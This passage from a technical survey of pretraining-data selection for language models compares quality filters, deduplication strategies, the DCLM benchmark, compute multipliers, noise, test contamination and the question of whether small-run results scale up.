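Density sampling roughly matched the full dataset with a fifth of the text, and only Ask-LLM clearly beat the full dataset. SemDeDup did poorly in this comparison, probably because keeping a quarter of an already deduplicated corpus means deleting a lot of text that isn't duplicated. Results on individual tests were less clear. On MMLU, T5-Large scored 43.6% with Ask-LLM's selection, 43.3% with a random selection and 40.7% with the full dataset, so the choice of pages explains little of the gain over the full dataset.

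Ask-LLM also requires running a language model on every page. Li and colleagues tried a similar method for DCLM-Baseline, but it did worse than fastText.

### Judging clusters instead of pages

Embeddings can reduce the cost of asking a large model. If similar pages tend to be of similar quality, a large model can rate a few pages from a cluster and the filter can apply the result to all of them. Busa-Fekete, Zimmert and colleagues (2026), in *TBDFILTERING*, a January 2026 study from Google, arrange the whole pool in a tree for this purpose. They start with each piece of text as its own cluster and merge every cluster with its nearest neighbour, five times over. The filter then works down from the top:

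1. Draw up to 100 random pieces from a cluster and have Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, rate each from 0 to 5.
2. Average the ratings and divide by 5.
3. If the average is above an upper threshold, keep the entire cluster. If it is below a lower threshold, discard the entire cluster.
4. If it falls in between, split the cluster into its parts and repeat.

The number of ratings is at most 2 × K × 100, where K is the number of clusters that the filter keeps or discards whole. If K is 1,000, the filter needs at most 200,000 ratings, however many pages the pool holds. Busa-Fekete and colleagues prove a limit on the error in each average, √(ln(1.3K/δ)/100), where δ is the accepted chance of failure. For 1,000 clusters and δ = 5%, the limit is 0.32. The thresholds used with the FineWeb-Edu prompt were 0.1 and 0.2, so this limit is too loose to guarantee much about the actual filter. In practice,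 the team used narrower statistical intervals.

Real web text does not split so cleanly. The model rated somewhat less than 10% of the pieces, which may still be a lot. One version of FineWeb has 5.85 billion documents, and rating even 1% of them would take over 100 times as many ratings as the 460,000 used to train the FineWeb-Edu classifier.

The experiments used models of 270 million, 1 billion and 4 billion parameters, trained for 172 billion tokens on text from FineWeb, C4 and the Pile. Filtering improved the average score on eight tests by 1–5%. The C4 result is hard to interpret because C4 has only 173 billion tokens, so a selection of 172 billion would include nearly all of it.

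The tree did better than the FineWeb-Edu classifier for the two smaller models and about the same for the largest. Busa-Fekete and colleagues call this comparison inconclusive because the classifier was trained on ratings from a different large model. Part of the tree's lead may therefore come from Gemini rating pages more accurately.

### Should every duplicate go?

In practice, developers leave many duplicates in their datasets. The DCLM-Baseline pipeline removes duplicates only within separate parts of the data, because comparing documents across the whole dataset was too hard to engineer, so copies in different parts remain. Fang and colleagues found that fuzzy duplicates made up 33% of a small version of the dataset and 83% of a version built from 20 times as many crawl files. They also note that the FineWeb team, which deduplicated in parts too, found that removing duplicates across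 the whole dataset did not always improve the model.

To find out why, Fang and colleagues cut DCLM-Baseline from 3.8 trillion tokens to 138 billion in four ways and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each result. The table gives MMLU accuracy and the average score over 22 tests, on the scale where 0 is random guessing.

| How they chose the documents | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or drop each group of copies whole | 34.1 | 25.1% |
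| Deduplicate everything, then sample at random | 41.7 | 28.5% |
| Sample at random | 44.4 | 42.2% |
| Keep one copy of each document that had seven or more | 45.8 | 40.0% |

Keeping groups whole gave by far the worst result. It reproduces the original pattern of duplication, so a document with 20 copies appears 20 times in a fairly small training set. This fits Chudnovsky and colleagues' finding that moderate repetition does harm.

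The other rows show that the number of copies a document has is still informative. A random sample of 3.6% of the documents has about a 52% chance of including at least one copy of a document that occurs 20 times, but only a 3.6% chance of including a document that occurs once. Random sampling therefore favours documents with many copies, while rarely taking the same one twice. Deduplicating first removes that preference, and the average fell by 2.7 points. Keeping only the most copied documents discards over 96% of the dataset, but the average was at least as high as with a random sample of the whole dataset.

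Fang and colleagues conclude that documents with many copies in DCLM-Baseline tend to be better. People may republish articles they find useful, and Common Crawl revisits well-connected sites across snapshots, but no one has tested either explanation directly. Copy count is probably a useful signal only after other filters have been applied, because the most repeated text in raw Common Crawl includes cookie warnings and menus.

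The size of the loss from deduplication is less certain than it appears in the table. With another team's deduplicated version of the same dataset, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 43.6, only 0.8 below the random sample. For a model of about 12 billion parameters, the gap was 1.7 points in the average score and 1.5 on MMLU. The table's drop of almost 14 points on MMLU therefore looks like a quirk of models that are just beginning to score above chance on that test.

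If copy count is useful as a signal but harmful as repetition, a developer can use the count to choose documents and then decide separately how often each should appear. Fang and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. Rank every document by its fastText quality score and again by its number of copies, and take the worse of the two ranks as its score.
2. Choose a function that turns the score into a target number of copies, t. It can give every document above a cutoff the same number, or give better documents more.
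3. Go through the dataset, and for each of a document's c existing copies make t random draws, each of which adds the document to the new dataset with probability 1/c.

A document with ten copies and a target of two gets 20 draws, each with a one-in-ten chance of including it, so it appears twice on average.

Taking one copy of each of the best documents gave an average of 46.1 and an MMLU score of 46.0%, the best result in the experiment. Allowing up to four copies of the best documents and fewer of the others gave 46.0 and 44.2%. The 46.1 average is 1.7 points higher than the random sample's, but its 0.3-point lead over the simple rule of seven or more copies is too small to be meaningful.

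Repeating good documents had no advantage here because 3.8 trillion tokens contain far more good text than a run of 138 billion tokens uses. Fang and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a pool of only 280 billion tokens that kept the original pattern of duplication. This pool had so few distinct documents that each had to be used about three times. Equal repetition gave an average of 40.4, compared with 41.2 when the documents with the highest fastText scores got up to five copies and the others fewer. The difference is again less than a point, but both averages are at least six points above the 34.1 from leaving the copies as the crawl produced them.

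## How are selection methods compared?

Researchers compare selection methods by training one model on each filtered dataset, because reading through the data reveals little about how well a model will learn from it. They keep the model's design, the training settings, the number of training tokens and the tests the same, so any difference in scores comes from the data or from chance.

Comparisons between finished models do not meet this standard. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 scores 66.2% on MMLU, and OLMo-1.7, an open model with 7 billion parameters, scores 54.0%. But Llama 3 trained on 15 trillion tokens and OLMo-1.7 on 2.1 trillion, so the gap is very weak evidence about the quality of their text.

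### DataComp-LM, a benchmark for datasets

Li and colleagues built DataComp-LM (DCLM), a benchmark for datasets, to standardise these comparisons. A participant picks one of five scales, builds a dataset, trains a model on it with the settings fixed for that scale, and runs 53 tests on the model. DCLM-Baseline is the best dataset Li and colleagues found using the benchmark.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Pool to choose from | FLOPs | Hours on one H100 chip |
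|---|---|---|---|---|
| 412 million | 8.2 billion | 469 billion | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 26 |
| 1.4 billion | 28.8 billion | 1.64 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | 240 |
| 2.8 billion | 55.9 billion | 3.18 trillion | 9.4 × 10²⁰ | 740 |
| 6.9 billion | 138 billion | 7.85 trillion | 5.7 × 10²¹ | 3,700 |
| 6.9 billion | 276 billion | 15.7 trillion | 1.1 × 10²² | 7,300 |

Each pool is a random sample of documents from DCLM-Pool. In the filtering track, participants may use only text from the pool for their scale. In the mixing track, they may also add text from other sources, such as Wikipedia or their own crawl. Li and colleagues ask all participants to report how much their data overlaps with the tests.

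The models take the tests straight after pretraining. Li and colleagues report accuracy on MMLU, an average over 22 tests that give fairly stable results even for small models, and an average over all 53. Both averages correct for guessing:

score = 100 × (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

On a test with four options, chance is 0.25, so an accuracy of 0.40 becomes a score of 20.

At every scale, the pool holds about 57 times as many tokens as the training run uses. A filter can therefore discard 98% of the pool before the run has to repeat any text, so DCLM compares filters only where raw text is plentiful. The full DCLM-Pool is large enough to keep that ratio for a run of about 4.2 trillion tokens, but Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion.

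The procedure also takes a lot of compute. Testing one filter at four retention rates with the 1.4-, 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models would take about 18,700 H100 hours. According to the *PCMind-2.1-Kaiyuan-2B Technical Report* (2025), full benchmarking of this kind requires too many resources for a practical pretraining project. Most studies therefore use one or two scales and a single retention rate.

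### The 2024 comparison of filters

Li and colleagues ran 416 baseline experiments with this set-up. In one group, they filtered the same pool with the RefinedWeb rules and then with different quality filters, and trained models of 1.4 billion parameters for 28.8 billion tokens. Most of these filters appear in earlier sections. PageRank ignores the text and scores a page by the links that lead to it. The "top-k" filter averages a small language model's k highest raw scores for each next word to estimate how confidently the model predicts it.

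| Quality filter | Average, 22 tests | Average, 53 tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 14.6 |
| PageRank, top 20% | 26.1 | 12.9 |
| SemDeDup | 27.1 | 13.8 |
| Linear classifier on embeddings | 27.2 | 14.0 |
| Ask-LLM | 28.6 | 14.3 |
| Perplexity, keeping the lowest | 29.0 | 15.0 |
| Top-k | 29.2 | 14.7 |
| fastText, instructions and Reddit answers | 30.2 | 15.4 |

FastText had the highest score on both averages, but it beat no filter by 2.7 points on the 22 tests and by only 0.8 on all 53. Three of the filters did worse than no filter on both averages. Keeping low-perplexity text helped in Li and colleagues' experiments but gave the worst results in Marion and colleagues'. One likely reason is that Li and colleagues trained their reference model on Wikipedia, books and scientific papers instead of web text.

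Later work has changed parts of this ranking. BETR, the method in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, used a fastText model trained on different labels and beat DCLM's classifier. In the *Beam Model Technical Report*, Reflection AI describes having a large model label several hundred thousand pages, then training two classifiers on the labels, one with fastText and one of its own design. Its own design matched the labels better and chose better training text, so fastText no longer beats every more elaborate classifier. Ask-LLM's modest result now looks like weaker evidence against using large models' ratings, since such ratings supply the labels for FineWeb-Edu's classifier and Beam's.

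In the mixing experiments, Li and colleagues replaced a third of each web dataset with Wikipedia, books, Stack Exchange, arXiv and GitHub, in the proportions used for Meta's first Llama model. For models with 1.4 billion parameters, the 22-test average rose from 23.7 to 25.9 for C4 and from 25.1 to 26.5 for RefinedWeb, but fell from 31.1 to 29.9 for DCLM-Baseline. Well-filtered web text was better than the curated sources, at least on these tests, which mostly measure language understanding. Li and colleagues still added code and mathematics when they trained their final model, to make it more broadly useful.

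### What loss and accuracy each miss

Comparing datasets by training loss doesn't work, although it would take much less compute than running 53 tests, because easy text gives a low loss whatever its value. A model trained only on cookie notices would soon predict them almost perfectly but would have learned almost nothing.

Validation loss is a fairer comparison if every model predicts the same held-out text, but the choice of that text can determine which method scores best. In experiments by Tirumala and colleagues and by Ankner and colleagues, for example, models trained on filtered text predicted held-out web text worse than the baselines but did better on benchmarks.

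Benchmark accuracy is closer to what developers want, but it is coarse. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.49 and a wrong answer 0.51 gets no credit, the same as a model that gives the right answer 0.01. Small models may also score at chance on a hard test regardless of their training data. Mizrahi and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models on 140 billion tokens for their quick comparisons because that was the smallest scale at which most datasets led to better-than-chance results on MMLU.

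One compromise is benchmark loss, which measures how improbable a model finds the correct answers. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 1,050 models of 4 million to 1 billion parameters, trained on 25 datasets. On five of the ten benchmarks, the probability that small models gave to the answers predicted which dataset would lead to better accuracy at 1 billion parameters more reliably than the small models' accuracy did.

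### From scale to loss to accuracy

Benchmark loss also changes smoothly with scale, so researchers can fit a formula to it and then translate the result into accuracy. Mizrahi and colleagues used this two-stage fit to compare 11 datasets. For each one they trained 53 models, with 50 million to 6.6 billion parameters and 1.1 to 152 billion training tokens, and then took these steps:

1. For each test, they measured every model's loss on the correct answers in bits per byte, a unit that does not depend on how the tokenizer splits the text.
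2. They fitted the usual scaling law, with one term for model size, one for training tokens and a floor, to those losses.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that turns a loss L into an accuracy: accuracy = c₁ / (1 + e^(−k(L − L₀))) + c₂.
4. They chained the two formulas to predict accuracy for any model size and number of tokens, and averaged over the ten tests.
5. They repeated the fits on 4,000 random resamples of the models to see how far the predictions varied.

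Because the curve is S-shaped, accuracy can change little even as a model improves. The table uses invented constants for a test with four options: c₁ = 0.75, c₂ = 0.25, k = −8 and L₀ = 0.8.

| Loss on the correct answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1.4 | 25.6% |
| 1.2 | 27.9% |
| 1.0 | 37.6% |
| 0.8 | 62.5% |

The loss falls by the same amount at each step, but accuracy rises by 2 points, then 10, then 25. Two datasets that produce losses of 1.4 and 1.2 would give almost equal test results with small models, but very different results once both models improved.

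Mizrahi and colleagues fitted the curve relating loss to accuracy separately for each dataset, because models with the same loss had different accuracies depending on their training text. They also had to change MMLU, because accuracy changes irregularly as loss falls when the model answers with a letter from A to D, as in the standard form. Scoring the full text of each option gave a smooth curve, though models trained with more than 10²¹ FLOPs usually got lower scores than they did with letters.

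Scaling-law prediction is not clearly better than comparing two small models at identifying the better of two datasets. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of it, and none was right more often than a direct comparison using the same compute, which was right about 80% of the time. However, they used a single ratio of 100 tokens per parameter, so they could not test the full formula that Mizrahi and colleagues fitted. Scaling-law fits are more useful for estimating how much compute a better dataset saves.

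### The compute multiplier

The compute multiplier is how many times more compute the baseline dataset needs to match the new dataset's result. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls this compute efficiency and gives a simple way to calculate it from validation loss.

Reflection AI's researchers train the baseline on a "ladder" of models of increasing size, with a constant number of tokens per parameter. They count only active parameters, since Beam is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses just 23.4 billion of its 501.3 billion parameters for any one token. To the baseline's losses they fit

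L(C) = a·C^b + c

where C is training compute, b is negative and c is the loss that remains however much compute the baseline gets. If a model trained on the new dataset reaches loss L with compute C, they turn the formula round to find the compute at which the baseline would reach L, and divide by C:

multiplier = ((L − c) / a)^(1/b) / C

With a = 100, b = −0.1, c = 1 and C = 10²¹ FLOPs, the baseline's loss is 100 × 10^(−2.1) + 1, or about 1.79. If the new dataset lowers the loss to 1.75 with the same compute, the baseline would need (0.75/100)^(−10) ≈ 1.78 × 10²¹ FLOPs to match it, so the multiplier is about 1.78.

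Loss falls so slowly as compute grows that lowering it by about 2.5% takes 78% more compute. For the same reason, the multiplier is sensitive to small errors in the fit. If the fitted floor c were 1.2 instead of 1, with the same exponent and the same baseline loss at 10²¹ FLOPs, the multiplier would be 2.17 instead of 1.78.

Reflection AI used this measure to compare its quality classifier with DCLM's. Each classifier sorted the same English web corpus into quality tiers, and the models trained on the tiers in the same schedule, so only the ranking of the pages differed. Averaged over the ladder, Reflection AI's classifier had a multiplier of 1.35 on held-out web text. Held-out code and scientific text served as a control, since a change in the English web data should barely affect performance on them.

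The ladder also handles scarce data differently from DCLM. Beam's final run repeated some of its sources several times, while a small model with access to the same sources would see only fresh text. The researchers shrink the available data in proportion to each model's training length, so that every model on the ladder repeats text about as often as the final one. Even small tests then reflect the harm from the repetition that a strict filter causes.

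Mizrahi and colleagues calculate the multiplier from benchmark accuracy instead. They divide the range of accuracies into bins, compare the compute each dataset needs to reach each bin, and average the ratios. The results depend heavily on the benchmark. The table shows the multipliers of two selections relative to unfiltered text from DCLM-RefinedWeb.

| Test | DCLM-Baseline | BETR aimed at these ten tests |
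|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 10.2 | 17.9 |
| MMLU | 5.7 | 5.7 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 3.1 |
| PIQA | 1.0 | 9.7 |
| Average accuracy, ten tests | 2.6 | 4.7 |

DCLM-Baseline saves 90% of the compute on school science questions and none on physical common sense, so a single multiplier is hard to interpret without knowing which test was used. The multiplier also depends on the baseline. The same kind of classifier had a multiplier of only 1.9 on text from Nemotron-CC, where models trained on unfiltered text already did better.

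### Telling a gain from noise

Training the same model twice on the same data gives different scores if the initial weights or the order of the text change. Mizrahi and colleagues measured this by training ten models of 7 billion parameters on one dataset. The standard deviation of the scores was 1.10 points on MMLU, 1.33 on WebQuestions (a test of factual questions) and 0.18 on HellaSwag. For the average over all ten tests, it was 0.24.

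The gap between two single runs varies √2 times as much as either run does. With these figures, chance alone would produce a difference of at least about 0.7 points in the average, or 3 points on MMLU, about one time in twenty. In the DCLM comparison of filters, fastText's 2.7-point lead over no filter is therefore probably real, but its one-point lead over the next filter is less certain. The noise in that comparison may be larger, because the models were smaller and the correction for guessing enlarges every difference. At 1 billion parameters, Magnusson and colleagues found standard deviations as high as 2 points on most single tests for some datasets, and judged each dataset by the mean of three runs.

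Repeating every run three times triples the compute needed. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) looked for a way to estimate the noise with less compute. They trained 20 models of 1 billion parameters, changing only the starting values in ten and only the order of the data in the other ten. Tests that varied a lot between these runs also varied a lot between the last checkpoints (saved versions) of a single run (R² of 0.82 and 0.86). On ARC-Challenge, accuracy varied within a range of 1.7 points over the last 30 checkpoints of 1-billion-parameter models. A researcher can therefore estimate the noise from one run without extra training.

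A test with low noise is still not useful if every dataset gets nearly the same score. Heineman and colleagues divide the spread of scores between models (the largest difference divided by the mean) by the noise within a run (the standard deviation of the last checkpoints' scores divided by their mean). If scores range from 40 to 50 on one test and from 44 to 46 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on both, the ratios are 20 and 4. HellaSwag has low noise but also little spread between small models, while ARC-Challenge has a large spread but also high noise. Small models' scores on tests with a higher ratio better predicted which of two datasets would do better at 1 billion parameters (a correlation of 0.79). Neither spread nor noise alone was a good guide. Averaging several checkpoints and dropping the noisiest parts of a test both helped.

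For validation loss, Reflection AI ignores any change in the compute multiplier of 5% or less, because random starting values and sampling can cause changes that large. With the constants in the worked example, 5% corresponds to a difference in loss of only 0.004. The company also requires the gain to appear reliably across the ladder. It found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters.

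### Leaked test questions

Test questions often appear on the web, and a model that has seen them in training may score well by remembering them. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched DCLM-Baseline and classified 27.7% of MMLU's questions, 32.6% of ARC-Challenge's and 32.3% of ARC-Easy's as contaminated.

The usual check for leaked benchmark questions is to remove them from the training data and train again. Li and colleagues searched DCLM-Baseline for pages that contained an MMLU or HellaSwag question and at least one of its answer options, and deleted the matching passages. A 6.9-billion-parameter model trained on 276 billion tokens of the remaining data scored 52.7% on MMLU and 78.4% on HellaSwag, compared with 51.8% and 77.9% before the deletion. Leaks evidently did not produce DCLM-Baseline's advantage in this run. But 276 billion tokens is about 7% of the dataset, so the run would have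 included few of the leaked questions, and a longer run would include more.

Exact matching also misses reworded questions. Mizrahi and colleagues searched for shared runs of 8 to 13 words in their main pool, but skipped this search for Nemotron-CC because a model wrote much of its text by rephrasing web pages.

Quality filters can make leaks of test questions more common, as the *Gaperon* experiment described earlier suggests. The researchers hid 35 test questions among 99,965 web pages. DCLM's classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K (school mathematics) question in the top 5%, so even a very strict filter would keep them. *Gaperon*'s own classifier, which scores pages for accuracy and clarity rather than resemblance to teaching material or answers to instructions, did not noticeably favour them.

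The same researchers found 24% of MMLU's questions word for word in the training data of OLMo 2, which includes DCLM text, compared with 1% for its predecessor. OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model scored 6.2 points higher on those questions than on the rest. Nine other models also scored higher on them, by 3.8 to 8.5 points, so the gap isn't clear evidence that leakage raised OLMo 2's score. The questions may be easier, or the other models may have seen them too.

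Contamination is a particular problem when comparing results across model sizes. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Kocyigit and colleagues that leaked questions inflate scores about 2.5 times as much at 8 billion parameters as at 1 billion. The benefit of a dataset with more leaked questions could therefore seem to grow with model size, even if its text were no better.

### Filters tuned to the tests

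Removing leaked questions does not help if researchers choose the filter by its test results. Li and colleagues chose their classifier's positive examples and its 10% cutoff this way, and most teams do something similar. BETR explicitly targets particular tests, and its weaker results on others show the drawback of this practice.

Noise can also make a filter look better than it is. Suppose a researcher trains one model with each of ten equally good filters. If the standard deviation of the scores is 0.24 points, the best of the ten will on average score about 0.37 points above its true level. The researcher will then report a gain that a second run would probably not reproduce.

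Publishing the plan before running the experiments, as Thrush and colleagues did, helps against this. So does judging a filter on tests that weren't used to build it, as Mizrahi and colleagues did with one version of BETR.

Reflection AI avoids most of the risk by relying on validation loss and using benchmarks mainly to check that a change does no harm. It still has to choose the held-out pages, and a filter that prefers pages similar to those will have an advantage.

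## Do gains found with small models hold for larger ones?

Developers choose filters by training small models, because testing every candidate at full size would take many times the compute of the final run. A filter chosen this way is useful only if its gain holds at full size. The evidence is mixed, partly because studies scale up their runs and measure the gain in different ways.

### How a steady gain can appear to shrink

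Researchers can scale up a training run by training a larger model on the same number of tokens, training the same model on more tokens, or increasing both at the compute-optimal ratio. They report the gain from data selection as a lead over the baseline in loss or benchmark points, or as a compute multiplier.

If a filter makes each token worth four unfiltered ones at any scale, then in the scaling law loss = A·D^(−α) + B·N^(−β) + E, it has the same effect as quadrupling D, the number of tokens. It does not change the model-size term, B·N^(−β). The table shows how the filter's lead changes with scale if α and β are both 0.3.

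| How the run grows | Filter's lead in loss | Compute that unfiltered text needs to catch up |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the parameters, same tokens | unchanged | 4 times as much |
| Same model, ten times the tokens | falls by 50% | 4 times as much |
| 3.2 times the parameters and 3.2 times the tokens | falls by 29% | 4 times as much |

With ten times the tokens, the filter saves the same factor of compute even though its lead in loss is halved, so a researcher who looked only at the lead would underestimate the filter's value.

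Benchmark accuracy also distorts comparisons between small and large models, because it levels off near a test's ceiling. On the invented S-shaped curve from the previous section, a fall in loss from 0.8 to 0.6 raises accuracy by 25 points, but an equal fall to 0.4 raises it by only 10. Accuracy also barely responds to loss near chance, so the same fall in loss there can raise a small model's accuracy less than a larger model's.

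### Compute savings across a thousandfold range

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks*, the study behind BETR, provides the broadest evidence that gains last as models grow. Mizrahi and colleagues used scaling laws fitted to more than 500 models to compare datasets along the compute-optimal path from 10¹⁹ to 10²² FLOPs. The text that BETR selected for the ten Core tests gave the highest average score on those tests at every budget in that range. BETR's compute multiplier over unfiltered text was 4.7 on both Nemotron-CC and DCLM-RefinedWeb. Its multiplier over the DCLM classifier's selection was 2.5 on Nemotron-CC and 1.8 on DCLM-RefinedWeb.

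These multipliers are averages over a range of accuracies, so they cannot show whether the gain changes with scale. A filter that saved a factor of 7 in small runs and 2.4 in large ones would also average 4.7. The fitted curves for BETR and the baselines keep the same order throughout, which is better evidence that the gain persists.

As on DCLM-RefinedWeb, BETR's multiplier over unfiltered text on Nemotron-CC varied widely between tests:

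| Test | Compute multiplier |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 10.4 |
| PIQA | 9.5 |
| MMLU | 5.2 |
| WebQuestions | 2.8 |
| Winogrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 1.8 |

Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection helps most when a test depends on information concentrated in particular pages. It helps less on tests that involve pronouns, because almost any fluent text gives a model some practice with them.

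### The same model with ten times the tokens

The same researchers also trained models of about 7 billion parameters on either 140 billion or 1.4 trillion tokens. The top row of the table gives the Core average for unfiltered text, and the other rows give each selection's lead over it in points. "Nemotron-CC high quality" is all the text that Nvidia's classifiers rated as high quality.

| Training text | DCLM-RefinedWeb, 140 billion | DCLM-RefinedWeb, 1.4 trillion | Nemotron-CC, 140 billion | Nemotron-CC, 1.4 trillion |
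|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 56.0 | 63.3 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| Nemotron-CC high quality | – | – | +1.3 | +0.8 |
| DCLM classifier | +5.0 | +1.5 | +2.7 | +1.0 |
| BETR aimed at Noncore | +4.9 | +1.7 | +3.6 | +1.7 |
| BETR aimed at Core | +6.3 | +3.2 | +5.1 | +2.6 |

Every lead shrank, and BETR's Core selection lost about half of its lead on each pool. Repetition cannot explain the drop on DCLM-RefinedWeb, where a tenth of the pool is 2.4 trillion tokens, more than the longer run used. A tenth of Nemotron-CC is 630 billion tokens, so the longer run there went through its text more than twice.

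The example above predicts a halving for a filter that saves the same factor of tokens at both lengths. The match is this close partly by chance, since the exponent of 0.3 is an assumption and accuracy is not linear in loss. The scores themselves allow another rough check. Unfiltered text from DCLM-RefinedWeb gained 7.3 points from ten times the tokens. If progress slows as runs get longer, the unfiltered model needs at most about 7 times the tokens to match BETR's result at the shorter length, and at least 2.7 times to match it at the longer one. The saving could therefore have fallen or stayed the same.

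The early lead and its decline are both larger on MMLU than on the other nine tests. At 140 billion tokens, the model trained on unfiltered text scored 27.4% on MMLU, barely above guessing, while the model trained on the DCLM classifier's selection scored 52.8%. With ten times the tokens, the scores were 54.6% and 63.1%, so the lead fell from 25.4 points to 8.5. On the other nine tests, the DCLM selection's average lead fell from 2.7 points to 0.8, and BETR's from 4.6 to 2.8. A comparison at 140 billion tokens therefore overstates how much the DCLM classifier helps a fully trained model, at least on these tests.

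The ranking of the filters changed much less than their lead over unfiltered text. On DCLM-RefinedWeb, BETR's Core selection beat the DCLM classifier's by 1.3 points at the shorter length and 1.7 at the longer one. On Nemotron-CC, it led by 2.4 and 1.6 points. Chance alone could explain these differences between lengths. Small runs therefore seem more reliable for ranking filters than for estimating how many points a filter will add.

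Results are mixed when the model grows too. D4's savings increased with model size, and perplexity filtering still beat random selection in Marion and colleagues' larger models. The gain Ankner and colleagues found shrank on Dolma but held steady on the Pile.

### Curves that cross

If the advantage of filtered text shrinks with scale but doesn't disappear, filtered text is still the better choice. A crossover is worse for a developer, because the dataset that gave better results in the small test gives worse results in the large run. In *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026) found that crossovers are common.

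QualityPajama is a suite of 23 datasets built from about 3 trillion tokens of English text in RedPajama-V2. Fourteen are filtered versions of that text. The filters remove adult content, apply formatting rules similar to C4's, group pages by PageRank or average sentence length, and remove duplicates at several levels of similarity. The other nine contain pages that a language model rewrote as articles, questions and answers, or textbook chapters, sometimes mixed with ordinary web text. None of the filters is a quality classifier like DCLM's, so the results mainly concern rules and deduplication.

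Ardalani and colleagues trained over 2,000 models with 100 million to 8 billion parameters. Training runs used up to 40 billion tokens on the filtered datasets and up to 200 billion on the rewritten ones. They measured loss on held-out text from Common Crawl and from sources in the Pile, then fitted a separate scaling law to each dataset. The table shows how the fitted data term, A·D^(−α), changed as they added filters one after another.

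| Filters applied | Coefficient A | Exponent α |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter only | 1,537 | 0.23 |
| Also adult content | 643 | 0.18 |
| Also formatting rules | 442 | 0.17 |
| Also exact duplicates | 157 | 0.16 |

A smaller coefficient lowers the loss, but a smaller exponent makes the loss fall more slowly as the data grows. Each filter in the table lowered both. Across all the filtered datasets, the rank correlation between the coefficient and the exponent was 0.96 for the data term and 0.88 for the model-size term.

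Much of this opposition is arithmetic, because A is the value the data term would have after a single token, while the measured runs used 100 million tokens or more. If two curves pass through the same point at 10 billion tokens, the steeper one must have the larger A. With exponents of 0.23 and 0.156 (the unrounded value for the last row), the two values of A would differ by a factor of 5.5 even though the datasets performed equally well at 10 billion tokens.

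The actual coefficients differ by a factor of 9.8, so the most heavily filtered text is better at 10 billion tokens, where its data term is 44% smaller. That term falls more slowly as tokens increase, so the less filtered text catches up. With the published constants, the two data terms meet at about 24 trillion tokens, 600 times the longest run used in the fit. Rounding alone makes that estimate very loose. If the exponent printed as 0.23 were really 0.225, they would meet at 220 trillion tokens, and if it were 0.235, at 3 trillion.

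Looser filters can also overtake stricter ones at larger compute budgets, and Mohri and colleagues report that unfiltered text eventually overtakes filtered text. Both results need evidence beyond QualityPajama, whose crossovers depend on fitted curves extrapolated far beyond the data. The largest run on a filtered dataset used about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs. Training Llama 3.1's 405-billion-parameter model, which Ardalani and colleagues mark on their charts as today's scale, took nearly 20,000 times as much.

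At that scale, their formulas predict that the best number of tokens per parameter is up to 182 times higher for one dataset than for another. In Mizrahi and colleagues' fits, by contrast, the best ratio stayed around 10 to 12 for every selection method. The two studies used different filters, but a 182-fold difference looks more like the result of unstable extrapolation than a property of the text.

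Similar caution applies to the savings that Ardalani and colleagues report from deduplication. Removing exact duplicates left 83% of the text and cut the compute needed by a factor of 100. Fuzzy deduplication at a similarity of 0.7 needed 300 times less compute than no deduplication and 10 times less than exact deduplication. These ratios are inconsistent, since savings of 100 and 10 times would combine to 1,000, not 300. They probably come from different points along the curves.

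Even the smaller figure, a hundredfold saving in compute, is far larger than other experiments suggest. In these fits, the part of the loss that more compute can remove falls roughly as C^(−0.11), so a hundredfold saving means that deduplication cut that part by about 40%. In Chudnovsky and colleagues' experiments, the most harmful level of repetition raised the total loss by at most 4.2%, and avoiding it reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 1.5 for the largest model. They used small models and artificial copies, but those differences seem unlikely to explain the gap between 1.5 and 100.

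Ardalani and colleagues also tested how stable their fits were, using 299 combinations of training set and test text. In 59% of them, the standard formula gave a value below 0.1 for E, the loss that remains at unlimited scale. Text is not that predictable, so some of the unavoidable error must have been included in the formula's terms for limited data and parameters. E was below 0.1 in 82% of fits based on fewer than 30 runs and 26% of those based on more than 45.

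When they pulled E towards a theoretical estimate, the share fell to 3.3%, and the filters still differed in their coefficients and exponents. The claim that filtering changes how fast loss falls is therefore better supported than any particular crossover or multiplier, because the 100-fold and 300-fold savings come from the original, less stable fits.

### How often does a small run pick the right dataset?

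A developer may only need to know which of two datasets is better. In DataDecide, Magnusson and colleagues tested whether small models can show this. They compared 25 datasets, which form 300 pairs, and measured how often the dataset that won at 150 million parameters also won at 1 billion. The small runs used about 2% as much compute as the large ones and picked the right dataset in roughly 80% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. That leaves about 60 wrong choices, although many of those are probably between datasets that perform almost equally well.

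Whether the gains hold depends on the test. Results from small models predicted the winner on ARC-Easy with 100,000 times less compute than the full run, while HellaSwag needed much larger models. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the only results that predicted the winner better than chance came from partly trained versions of the 1-billion-parameter models. Measuring the probability of the correct answer instead of accuracy made the winner predictable on two programming tests, even though the small models could solve hardly any of the problems. It did not help on two mathematics tests.

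A comparison at a single model size cannot predict a crossover, where the dataset that is better for small models becomes worse for larger ones. A success rate of 80% therefore implies that crossovers decide a minority of choices in this range. Magnusson and colleagues still saw curves cross often, and found it hard to tell real crossovers from noise. A scaling law can predict a crossover, but the better scaling laws they tested missed the larger model's accuracy by about 3 points on average, which is more than many filters gain.

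These comparisons use the same training settings for every dataset at a given model size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this can lead to choosing the wrong dataset, because the developer of a large model will tune the settings to the chosen dataset. Datasets should therefore be compared after the settings have been tuned to each one.

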